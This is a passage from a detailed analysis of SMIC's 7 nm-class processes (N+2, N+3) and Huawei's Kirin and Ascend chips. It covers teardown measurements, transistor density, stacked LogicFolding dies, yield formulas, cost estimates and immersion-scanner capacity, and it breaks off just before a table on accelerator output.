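The constant is the average number of transistors in a strip of cell one gate pitch wide. A NAND gate typically has four transistors across three gate pitches, or 1.33 per pitch, and the flip-flop must then have about 1.68 per pitch. N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm. Dividing the constant by their product, 12,996 nm², gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre.

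This is the density of an ideal block of logic. A real chip also contains memory, analogue circuits and unused space. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), Huawei's semiconductor chief, Tingbo He, puts the area utilisation of the company's phone chips at 68 percent.

Die photographs provide a check on the microscope measurements. Between N+2 and N+3, the gate pitch and the cell height each fell by 9.5 percent, which should shrink a circuit's area by 18 percent. The mid-sized processor cores in the Kirin 9030 are about 22 percent smaller than those in the Kirin 9020, with nearly the same design. Ahmad and Wagner attribute most of the reduction to the new process and the rest to a tighter layout. Blocks of cache memory shrank by 18 percent.

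### What a teardown can't show

Abt writes in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that TechInsights' analysis of a finished chip reveals its structures, materials and dimensions but can't identify the tools that made it. Ahmad and Wagner can tell double patterning from quadruple patterning, but they decline to say from a cross-section whether a layer was exposed with EUV or DUV light. The belief that SMIC works without EUV therefore rests on the export ban and the absence of any known EUV machine in China.

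A laboratory also cannot measure yield, because it examines only chips that passed their tests. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) treated the clean shapes of N+2's fins and wires and the small differences in performance between phones as signs of good yield, but conceded that this evidence was not conclusive. Cost figures come from modelling based on the physical analysis, as in Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*.

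Ahmad and Wagner measured the fins in only a handful of cuts and treat the absolute sizes as approximate. They are more confident in the differences between the two chips they compared.

### N+1: a mining chip

SMIC's first 7 nm-class chip was a bitcoin-mining processor, which TechInsights described in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. Asia Times points out that ComputeNorth, an American hosting company, had already advertised the MinerVa machine in April 2021 as using "the latest SMIC 7nm chip".

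Mining chips are an easy first product because they repeat one small circuit many times and need little memory. TechInsights thought the chip might be a step towards a "true 7nm process" that would also include dense memory cells. Abt expected SMIC's production capability to be very limited.

Analysts disagreed about whether N+1 deserved the 7 nm label. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, reported that it had the same gate pitch and second-metal-layer pitch as TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its fins were further apart. TechInsights compared the two companies' chips and found similarities with TSMC's 7 nm process. It published that result as *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, a title that goes beyond the evidence. By Abt's own account, a teardown can't show which equipment SMIC used, and the sanctions had cut SMIC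 off from only the most advanced Western machines.

### N+2: the Kirin 9000S

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in September 2023 without saying who had made its processor. TechInsights narrowed down the answer within about a day. Features on the die pointed to SMIC, and the smallest dimensions were finer than in SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than in any 5 nm process the firm had seen. Measurements of the gates, fins and lower wires placed the chip at 7 nm. In a later study, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, the firm called N+2 the most advanced process without EUV that it had found at a Chinese foundry able to make a complete system-on-chip. Making such a chip is a much harder test of a process than making a mining chip, because it combines processor cores, graphics, memory and a modem on one die.

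The Kirin 9000S measured 107 mm², almost the same as the 105 mm² Kirin 9000, which TSMC made for Huawei on its 5 nm process until US rules ended that business in 2020. The new chip had fewer transistors in that area, so Huawei had to cut parts of the design. Ahmad and Wagner note that the block for AI calculations went from three cores to two. Patel and colleagues still put the chip's performance level with that of Qualcomm phone chips that were one to two years old. In one comparison, the same small Arm core ran about as fast and used about as much power on N+2 as on a 4 nm-class process from Samsung.

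Evidence about the machines came from journalists. Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that SMIC had used ASML equipment for the chip. Koc and Hawkins (2024) added in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC had also used machines from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. They cited anonymous people with knowledge of the matter, some of whom said SMIC had obtained the American machines before the US ban of October 2022. The companies declined to comment or did not respond. The account is consistent with everything else known about the process, since Chinese toolmakers could not yet supply a full set of equipment for 7 nm.

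SMIC then stayed on N+2 for two more years. The Kirin 9020 of late 2024 had the same minimum features and dimensions as the Kirin 9000S, according to a TechInsights report that Wccftech quotes. Huawei improved the chip mainly by making its die 15 percent larger than its predecessor's.

### N+3: the Kirin 9030

In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) confirmed that the Kirin 9030 was made on a new process developed from SMIC's 7 nm technology. Before anyone had opened the chip, observers had guessed that it used a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. Six months after that report, Ahmad and Wagner published most of the dimensions. For comparison, they also cut open a cheap MediaTek phone chip, the Helio G99, which TSMC makes on N6, a process that uses EUV for some layers.

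| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Lowest metal pitch, M0 (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Next metal pitch, M1 (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch (nm) | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| M3 pitch (nm) | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Several of the pitches for N+2 and N6 are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report. The density of N+2 is calculated with the formula above, assuming that N+2 cells span the same number of gate pitches as N+3 cells.

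N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3's 5 percent lead in density comes entirely from its shorter cells. SMIC shortened them by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas in N6 the contact sits off to the side and takes up room. Both processes also save space by using only two fins per transistor and a single dummy gate between neighbouring cells.

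N+3 also has better-shaped fins than N6. They are less rounded at the top and about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times for N6. Tall, narrow fins carry more current for their width, and the gate controls them better, but they are harder to etch.

Working without EUV has affected the wiring. In the lowest layer, which needs quadruple patterning, the lines alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width. The trenches that hold the copper narrow toward the bottom, where there is a thick deposit of barrier material, which conducts worse than copper. Trenches in the next two layers have a more regular shape. N6 uses only double patterning throughout its lower wiring.

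Ahmad and Wagner also found only one set of standard cells in the Kirin 9030. TSMC offers N6 customers a dense set with two fins per transistor and a faster set with three, which designers use where timing is critical. The difference is probably because SMIC has fewer customers and Chinese designers have a narrower choice of design software.

### The comparison with Intel 18A

N+3 has finer wires in its lowest layer than Intel's 18A but is 38 percent less dense. That puts 18A's densest cells at roughly 183 million transistors per square millimetre.

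M0 only makes short connections inside a single cell. M2 is the first layer to carry signals between cells, and its pitch in N+3 is an ordinary 40 nm. SMIC made M0 so fine in order to fit five wires between the power rails of each cell, while N+2 and N6 fit four in taller cells. M0's pitch reflects how crowded the cell is, and Intel relieves that crowding by delivering power from the back of the wafer.

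Intel's 18A process can go below 36 nm, to an M0 pitch of 32 nm, but the Panther Lake processors that Intel ships mostly use high-performance cells with looser wiring. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A has gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel completely. This gives better control of the current than a fin, which the gate covers on only three sides.

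### How close is N+3 to 5 nm?

TechInsights concluded in its December 2025 article that N+3 was "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, however, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5 nm class.

The SemiAnalysis figures are consistent with both descriptions. Ahmad and Wagner put the density of TSMC's 5 nm process at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 is 18 percent less dense than that but 22 percent denser than N+2, SMIC's previous process, so SMIC has closed a little less than half the density gap between N+2 and TSMC's 5 nm process.

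The two laboratories agree that the Kirin 9030 uses a new process, which extends SMIC's 7 nm technology and is not equivalent to 5 nm. They compete for the same customers, so neither has much reason to protect the other's conclusions. TechInsights releases its density figures only to subscribers, so the public can't compare them with the other laboratory's. It also reserves for subscribers the list of masks it reconstructed for *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which could be used to check the mask counts that outsiders have estimated for N+3.

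The later measurements show that gate pitch and cell height shrank by equal proportions from N+2. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware had wrongly inferred from the TechInsights work that the gate pitch had barely changed and that almost all of the gain came from the wiring.

In a 2023 SemiAnalysis forecast, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have a "true 5nm" process, which they called N+3, in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 arrived on schedule but with a lower density of 113.4 million.

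### Performance and power

Density matched N6, but the Kirin 9030 competes with phone chips that TSMC makes on much newer processes. Ahmad and Wagner rate it about level with Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core does roughly as much work per clock cycle as the Cortex-X2, which Arm designed in 2021. These are the leads of other cores over it:

| Core | Work per clock cycle | Integer speed |
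|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 (2020) | 35% more | 57% faster |
| Arm C1 Ultra | 45% more | 2 times as fast |
| Apple M5 | 60% more | 2.7 times as fast |

The M1 core draws about the same power as Huawei's, 4.5 watts. Apple's small low-power core is 20 percent faster than Huawei's biggest core and draws only 1 watt, so it does more than five times as much work per unit of energy.

This gap reflects both SMIC's process and Huawei's design. Dividing the M5's lead in speed by its lead in work per clock cycle leaves a factor of 1.7, which is its advantage in clock frequency. The manufacturing process strongly affects frequency, because better transistors switch faster at a given voltage. Work per cycle depends more on the design, though a denser process helps by giving designers more transistors for wider cores and larger caches. Huawei's designers noticeably improved two of the three types of core.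 The smallest became 45 percent more efficient in integer work, while the middle one became faster but used 7 percent more energy for the same integer work. Neither could hold its rated top frequency.

Graphics improved the most. The Kirin 9030's graphics processor is 70 to 79 percent faster than its predecessor's in two common tests, because Huawei used the denser process to fit six compute units instead of four. It slightly outperforms Apple's A16 from 2022 in one of them. The best Android chips that Ahmad and Wagner compared it with were still 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast.

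The lag behind Android rivals seems to have grown from one or two years in 2023 to about three in 2025. SMIC spent most of that time on N+2 while TSMC moved its customers to new processes.

### AI processors and a second foundry

SMIC also makes Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Tingbo He's paper lists the Ascend 910C for 2025 and the Ascend 950 for 2026. Both combine several dies in one package, which lets Huawei avoid making a single very large die. Public dimensions for N+3 come from phone chips, and Ahmad and Wagner discuss its use in Ascend processors only as a possibility. A 140 mm² phone chip is easier to make than a large AI die because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

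A second Chinese company, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun to make 7 nm-class chips. It planned to reach several thousand wafers per month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, which cites Reuters. Huawei reportedly helped, and the Chinese AI chip designer Biren intends to use the line. The planned volume is small compared with TSMC's total of about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its generations.

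SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to, according to Ahmad and Wagner. They expect other AI chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, to benefit. The licensing weakens any export control that names SMIC's fabs, because a second foundry now has the knowledge, though Hua Hong still needs its own immersion scanners.

### A stacked chip: the Kirin 9050 Pro

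Huawei's newest phone processor gains density without finer patterning by stacking two dies and joining them with copper contacts 1.5 micrometres apart, a method Huawei calls LogicFolding. The chip first appeared in a folding phone in September 2026, according to TechNode (2026). In the Mate 90 series, only the Pro Max and more expensive versions use it. The ordinary Mate 90 still has the Kirin 9030, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) in the state-owned Global Times.

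Photographs of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, relays an analyst's view that the logic die uses N+3 and the memory die N+2. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the Chinese technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open and reached the same conclusion. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it.

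In TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, the Taiwanese professor B.W. Yang says Huawei bonds whole wafers together because export rules restrict the machines that place individual dies on a wafer. Bonding whole wafers requires dies of matching size, so equal dies are consistent with Yang's explanation.

Huawei defines LogicFolding as spreading a circuit's logic over several layers, so that signals travel a short distance up or down instead of a long one sideways. AMD's V-Cache instead puts a memory die above or below a processor. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, questions how much logic Huawei has stacked, since the lower die holds mostly cache and input/output circuits. Bùi notes that each major block spans both dies. In the fastest core, however, most of the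 execution units are in the upper die, and the caches lie directly beneath them. The design is thus closer to AMD's than Huawei's definition suggests, though its connections are far denser. Tingbo He calls this first version deliberately conservative and says Huawei folded only selected critical paths.

Huawei says transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre. The starting figure describes the same process as the teardown's 113.4 million, but Huawei calculates density differently. It divides 2 by the product of gate pitch and cell height, while the Bohr metric divides 1.474 by that product. Huawei's formula gives 154 million for N+3's dimensions. Converted to the Bohr metric, 238 million becomes about 175 million, slightly below the 183 million that Intel's 18A achieves in a single layer.

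Stacking also uses more silicon. The two dies total 241 mm², compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro. The area made on N+3 falls by 14 percent, which frees some of SMIC's most difficult capacity, but each phone now needs a second die of the same size made on N+2, and both dies take time on immersion scanners.

The main benefit is lower power use. By Huawei's own measurements, at equal performance the fastest processor core uses 41 percent less power, graphics 58 percent less and AI calculations 66 percent less. TechSoda reports that the core voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Switching energy varies with the square of the voltage, so this change alone would save about a third. Shorter wires, which take less charge to switch, could plausibly account for the rest of the 41 percent. The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that the chip cuts Huawei's lag behind Apple from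 about four years to three, and names heat and yield as the remaining problems for mass production.

### Projections: N+4, N+5 and more layers

No chip made on a successor to N+3 is known. Ahmad and Wagner have worked out what the next two processes could look like if SMIC uses the remaining ways to shrink its cells:

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density (million per mm²) | Comparable process |
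|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 (measured) | 57 | 228 | 113.4 | TSMC N6 |
| N+4 (projected) | 54 | 198 | 137.8 | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 (projected) | 53 | 170 | 163.6 | Intel 18A, high-performance cells |

For N+4, SMIC would go back from five M0 wires per cell to four and narrow the gap between the two types of transistor in each cell. Intel and TSMC have both narrowed that gap, but on processes that use EUV. With fewer wires inside the cell, connections are harder to route, and at least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning.

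N+5 would depend on moving the power supply to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done. The wiring on the front could then be spaced slightly wider, with M0 going back to about 34 nm. But SMIC would have to master thinning the wafer, aligning patterns on its back and making contacts from that side. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+5 to reach its density at a much higher cost than the leading processes. They give no dates for either step.

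Huawei's roadmap relies on stacking instead. The company plans phone processors that run at 3.39 GHz in 2027 and 4 GHz in 2029, up from 3.1 GHz in 2026. The 2027 chip already exists as test silicon, while the later ones are still designs. Tingbo He expects LogicFolding to reach AI processors around 2030 with the Ascend 990. Tingbo He also expects density to approach 400 million transistors per square millimetre between 2026 and 2035, with three or more active layers.

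Huawei's target of 400 million is equivalent to about 295 million on the Bohr metric, the figure Ahmad and Wagner show for Huawei in 2031. They think getting there from 215 million in 2030 would take a third layer of logic, some use of EUV, or much finer DUV patterning. Huawei presents the target as equal to the industry's coming 1.4 nm generation, but it counts the transistors in all the layers of a stack and divides by the area of one layer. Counted the same way, AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that stacks a TSMC 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, would have 460 million in 2026.

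## What do the extra steps cost in yield and money?

Teardowns can't reveal yield, so outsiders have to estimate it. The simplest estimate needs two numbers, the area of the chip and the density of fatal defects:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, so a chip has A × D fatal defects on average. If defects land at random and independently of one another, the formula gives the share of chips with none.

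Yield falls exponentially with die area, so a process that works for phone chips can produce too few working large AI processors. The table compares a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030 with an accelerator die of 665 mm². Analysts often quote that area for the dies in Huawei's Ascend processors, though Huawei has not confirmed it.

| | D = 0.2 per cm² | D = 0.5 per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 140 mm² | 76% | 50% |
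| Accelerator die, 665 mm² | 26% | 4% |
| Accelerator die, if defects cluster | 33% | 11% |
| Accelerator die with two spare cores | 56% | 18% |

If the Ascend die were only 500 mm², the figures in the second row would be 37 and 8 percent.

Defects tend to cluster. A scratch may put ten defects on one chip and none on its neighbours, so more chips survive than the simple formula predicts. To account for this, engineers often use Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. The third row uses α = 3, which raises the phone chip's yield by only a small amount, less than 4 percentage points at either defect density.

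Neither formula covers parametric yield, the share of working chips that run fast enough and use little enough power. Patel and colleagues considered it the more important unknown for SMIC's N+2. A chipmaker can raise it by loosening the test limits, but then the chips it sells vary more. Patel and colleagues cite a Qualcomm phone chip made by Samsung, whose performance differed by more than 10 percent between phones.

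### How added steps lower the yield

Every deposition, exposure, etch and cleaning step can leave a particle, a residue or a broken line, and D is roughly the sum of what all the steps contribute. By the earlier count, the critical layers of a 7 nm chip need about 35 exposures without EUV and 15 with it. If each extra exposure, with its films and etches, adds 0.005 fatal defects per cm², the 20 extra exposures raise D by 0.1. That would reduce the number of working phone chips by 13 percent and working accelerators by 49 percent. The 0.005 is only an illustration, but any rise in D lowers the yield of the larger die much more.

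A misaligned exposure can spoil cuts across a whole wafer, or mainly near its edge, where wafers warp most. Because these overlay failures aren't randomly distributed, a single value of the defect density D describes them poorly.

### Spare cores

Designers can make many damaged dies usable. Memory blocks contain spare rows that replace faulty ones, and an AI processor has many identical cores, some of which the maker can switch off. The last row of the table assumes that 30 cores fill 60 percent of the die and that Huawei sells the die as a 28-core chip. The die is then usable with up to two faulty cores, but a defect anywhere else still ruins it. At D = 0.5, this raises the yield from 4 to 18 percent.

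Huawei may do something similar with phone chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the Kirin 9030 Pro has 14 cores and the ordinary version has 12. The ordinary version could be a Pro with faulty cores switched off, but Huawei could also be disabling working cores to offer a cheaper model.

### Where the published yields come from

SMIC does not publish its yields, and none of the circulating figures is an independent measurement. The most repeated ones come from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters or the Financial Times.

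| Figure | Chip or process | First reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| D of about 0.14 | N+2 | September 2023 | hearsay from China |
| under a third of TSMC's yield | SMIC 7 nm | February 2024 | unnamed experts, Financial Times |
| 50% | SMIC 7 nm | February 2024 | unnamed engineers' guess |
| about 20% | Ascend 910C on N+2 | November 2024 | leak from one person, Reuters |
| about 50% | Ascend 910B | November 2024 | leak, Reuters |
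| nearly 40% | Ascend 910C on N+2 | February 2025 | leak from two people, Financial Times |
| 30–40% | SMIC 5 nm | February 2024 | unnamed engineers' guess |
| about 30% | SMIC 5 nm | before production | forecast in the Korean press |
| a third of TSMC's yield | SMIC 5 nm | before production | broker's data, via a tipster |
| 60–70% | SMIC 5 nm | 2025 | tipster's claim |

The widely cited 20 percent yield figure comes from a Reuters report of 21 November 2024, which The Edge Malaysia (2024) carried. A person briefed on the results said that Huawei's Ascend 910C had a yield of around 20 percent on N+2, a 7 nm-class process. The figure describes one large AI chip at a time when Huawei had sent out samples but not begun mass production. DIGITIMES dates it to September 2024, probably by confusing it with an earlier Reuters report about late deliveries to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

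The same Reuters report gave the older 910B a yield of about 50 percent. This is odd because *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two products can use the same die. The 910C joins two of these dies in one package. If Huawei paired them without testing them first, 50 percent per die would become 25 percent per pair, and assembly losses could account for the rest of the gap. The 910C might also need more working cores. In the model above, when 20 percent of accelerator dies are perfect, 49 percent are usable with two spare cores. The leaks don't show which explanation is right, or whether the two figures count dies the same way.

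By February 2025 the yield had risen to nearly 40 percent, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times, cited by Zuhair in *Huawei's Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA's H100*. DIGITIMES adds that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. TrendForce reports that the yield had been 20 percent a year earlier, but Reuters had reported 20 percent only three months before. Whether the improvement was steady or very sudden depends on which report had the more current figure.

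Converting these yields into defect densities makes it possible to compare them with phone chips. The conversion uses the simple formula, a 665 mm² die and no spare cores:

| Reported Ascend yield | Implied D (per cm²) | Implied yield of a 140 mm² phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 71% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 82% |
| 60% (target) | 0.08 | 90% |

So a 20 percent yield for the Ascend is compatible with good yields for phone chips. In 2023, Patel and colleagues had heard that N+2 had a defect density (D) of about 0.14 per square centimetre, and that TSMC's N5 and N6 had about half that. They dismissed a rumour that only 10 percent of N+2 chips worked. For the 107 mm² Kirin 9000S, that yield would have required a D of 2.2, fifteen times the figure they had heard.

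The Financial Times's "less than a third" also makes sense only for a particular die size. A 665 mm² die would yield 63 percent at TSMC's supposed defect density (D) of 0.07, and 20 percent is just under a third of that. The same ratio for a phone chip would imply a disastrous process. The sources agree fairly well if the low figures all refer to Ascend dies, although the D of 0.14 that Patel and colleagues heard in 2023 is better than the 0.24 implied a year later.

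The 5 nm figures have much weaker support. Asia Times quoted engineers on what SMIC "may be able to" achieve. The 30 percent figure is an expectation from the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, which a user copied to the SemiWiki forum. Wccftech traces the "third of TSMC's" figure to the Korean broker Kiwoom Securities, but it is suspiciously close to the ratio the Financial Times had reported for 7 nm. Another Wccftech article presents the claim of 60 to 70 percent as unbelievable. All of these figures predate the first N+3 chip, and N+3 turned out to have the density of a 7 nm process.

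### A price that became a cost

The claim that SMIC's chips cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's can be traced to a February 2024 Financial Times story. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, the story quoted three people close to Chinese chip designers, who said SMIC charged that much more for 5 nm and 7 nm products. *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024) dates the story to 6 February and warns that its anonymous sources probably had an interest in how Chinese chipmaking looked. The story also predicted 5 nm production that year, which didn't happen.

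Some outlets, such as Evertiq in *SMIC*, correctly reported the figure as a price. But Sohail, in *SMIC's 5nm Chip Prices Could Be Up To 50 Percent More Expensive*, reported it as the cost of producing 5 nm chips. By April 2026, the American Enterprise Institute was writing that SMIC's 5 nm process was 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's, "with yields as low as 20 percent". That claim combines a price premium for two process generations with the yield of an AI chip made on N+2.

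Reuters reported in November 2024 that SMIC charged up to 50 percent more for advanced chips, so the price premium has some support. But a price includes the seller's margin and may reflect a subsidy, so it doesn't directly show what the chips cost to make. At 7 nm, the lack of EUV can't explain the premium, because TSMC's N7 doesn't use EUV either. SMIC's lower yield, its smaller volumes and its customers' lack of alternatives are better explanations.

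### What makes a wafer more expensive

The best itemised estimate comes from Patel and colleagues in 2023, for a 5 nm process. They estimated that working without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography makes up about 30 percent of the cost of such a process, so the whole wafer would cost 17 to 18 percent more, which they rounded to 20 percent. This excludes any loss of yield, and the true increase is larger if their lithography costs leave out the added deposition and etching.

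Patel and colleagues assume a realistic rate of about 165 exposures per hour, or roughly a million a year for a scanner that works 70 percent of the time. If the fab writes off a $70 million machine over five years, each exposure costs $14, so twenty more add only $280 to a wafer. For a fab that can't buy more scanners, the larger cost is lost output. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. At that rate, the same scanners finish a third to a half fewer wafers.

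Masks are a fixed cost for each chip design. If a mask costs $100,000, twenty extra ones add $200 per wafer on a run of 10,000 wafers, but only $20 on a run of 100,000. Phone chips reach large volumes. In October 2026 Huawei said it had shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. An AI processor that sells in smaller numbers has a higher mask cost per wafer.

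Spacers require extra deposition, etch and measurement machines, which raise costs but don't relieve the shortage of scanners. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 doesn't match TSMC's N6 in cost or maturity.

Extra layers also take time, by a common rule of thumb 1 to 1.5 days per mask for each wafer. Making 5 nm chips without EUV takes about 34 more masks, which would add five to seven weeks. The fab then has more money tied up in unfinished wafers, and its engineers wait longer to learn whether a change has worked, so yield improves more slowly.

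The last cost is scrapped wafers. If the fab measures a wafer before etching and finds a misaligned exposure, it can strip the resist and run the wafer through the scanner again. After the etch, the error is permanent. A wafer that fails late in production wastes months of earlier work.

For large dies, lost yield can easily outweigh the other items:

cost per good die = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield)

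If a wafer costs 20 percent more at SMIC than at TSMC, and defect densities are 0.14 per cm² at SMIC and 0.07 at TSMC, a good 140 mm² phone chip costs 32 percent more at SMIC and a good 665 mm² accelerator die costs 91 percent more. If SMIC's defect density were 0.24, the accelerator die would cost almost four times as much as at TSMC. The engineers who told Asia Times that 5 nm chips made without EUV could cost "several times" more may have had such cases in mind. The 20 percent estimate covers only the wafer.

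### Who accepts such costs?

The yield a chip needs to be profitable depends on its selling price. Reuters reported that advanced chips need yields above 70 percent to be commercially viable. According to DIGITIMES, the Financial Times reported that the Ascend line became profitable at about 40 percent. About 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a wafer. If the wafer costs $15,000, a good die costs $940 at a yield of 20 percent, $470 at 40 percent and $270 at 70 percent. An accelerator that sells for thousands of dollars can absorb these differences.

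The shortage of chips is harder to absorb. At a 20 percent yield, a wafer supplies 16 good dies, enough for eight 910Cs. The same defect density would give about 320 working phone chips from one wafer. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend dies because phone processors made better business sense. Reuters reported that low yields had forced Huawei to cut its production targets for the 910B. ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 of them in 2024 and received fewer than 30,000 by July. *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024) described similar trouble.

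US rules keep Huawei from ordering at TSMC, so it has to weigh SMIC's price against having no advanced chips of its own. Reuters' source said Huawei would serve strategic government and corporate orders first. Such customers may value a secure supply more than a low price. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* argued that China could ignore the profit motive if it wanted the chips for self-sufficiency and national security. Douglas Fuller, an expert on the Chinese chip industry, told the Financial Times that 5 nm "might happen" if money is no object, but he wondered whether it was only a demonstration for the government.

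SMIC as a whole is profitable. Its net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Its fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity, and it was raising prices for customers whom sanctions had left with few other suppliers. Third-quarter revenue rose again to $3.19 billion (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But the products that SMIC's co-chief executive credited for the growth, such as power-management and controller chips, mostly use older processes. Profits from these older processes could cover losses at 7 nm, and SMIC's accounts don't separate the two.

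The size of the subsidy is equally unclear. In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected government support to make even a 5 nm process without EUV economical for SMIC, but they did not estimate the amount of support.

### Large AI dies on N+3

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) judged that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. It argued, in line with the yield formula, that a new process dependent on DUV multipatterning will have too many defects for AI dies, which are much larger than phone chips. It thought China might persist out of national pride.

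Huawei could still sell phones if the defect density (D) were 1.0 per square centimeter, because a quarter of its Kirin 9030 chips would work and it could sell them at a high enough price. But fewer than one in 700 accelerator dies would be free of defects, and spare cores wouldn't make many of the others usable.

N+2 is better evidence against TechInsights' judgement. SMIC uses it to make large Ascend dies in volume, also without EUV, so DUV patterning alone doesn't rule out large dies. The reported 40 percent yield came about 18 months after the first N+2 phone went on sale. On the same schedule, N+3 would reach that yield in spring 2027. It could take longer, because N+3 uses quadruple patterning in its wiring and leaves less room for overlay error. TechInsights' judgement is therefore more convincing as a description of N+3 in early 2026 than as a permanent limit.

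Huawei can also use smaller dies. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argued that joining them with advanced packaging would let Chinese companies produce commercially viable chips in large volumes at reasonable yields. This is consistent with the March article, which was about large dies. Splitting a 665 mm² design into four dies of 166 mm² raises the yield per die from 26 to 72 percent at D = 0.2, and from 4 to 44 percent at D = 0.5.

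The gain depends on testing the dies before joining them. If Huawei assembled four untested dies, the chance that all four worked would fall back to 26 or 4 percent. The links between dies also take up area and use power. If they made each die 10 percent larger, the 44 percent die yield would drop to 40 percent. Some packages also fail during assembly. If each of four joints succeeds 99 percent of the time, 96 percent of packages survive.

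Huawei's LogicFolding doesn't offer the same benefit, because the Kirin 9050 Pro's makers reportedly bond whole wafers and so can't discard bad dies before bonding them to good ones. If both of its dies had the same defect density, 62 percent of the stacks would work at D = 0.2 and 30 percent at D = 0.5, compared with 76 and 50 percent for the single-die Kirin 9030.

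## How many AI chips can the machines supply?

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026. An accelerator is the complete package that a data centre buys, containing logic dies that do the calculations and memory that supplies their data. China's immersion scanners could print enough logic dies for many times that number, but other parts of the supply chain, above all memory, limit production.

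### From scanner passes to accelerators

The American Enterprise Institute starts from the 90 or so immersion scanners that China bought in 2024, each with a ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year. It concludes that they could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts, without giving a period or the steps in between. The steps might look like this:

1. At the ceiling, 90 machines make 216 million passes a year.
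2. No scanner runs without a pause. At 60 percent of the ceiling, each machine makes 1.44 million passes, a little below the 1.7 million that the NXT:2000i's record daily pace would give. The total is then 130 million.
3. A 7 nm wafer needs about 40 immersion passes. The critical layers take about 35 by the earlier count, and a few other layers are probably too fine for dry scanners.
4. Dividing 130 million by 40 gives 3.2 million wafers a year, or 270,000 a month.

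Less generous assumptions roughly halve the result. SemiAnalysis's 2023 cost estimate implied that each scanner makes about a million passes a year, and a wafer on SMIC's N+3 process might need 60 passes. At those rates, the same 90 machines could process 125,000 wafers a month.

The number of accelerators depends on die size and yield. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main product of 2025, joins two dies of about 665 mm², and leaks have put its yield at 20 and later 40 percent. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm², according to Epoch AI, which thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield. About 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones fit on a wafer. The table applies the same two defect densities to both designs:

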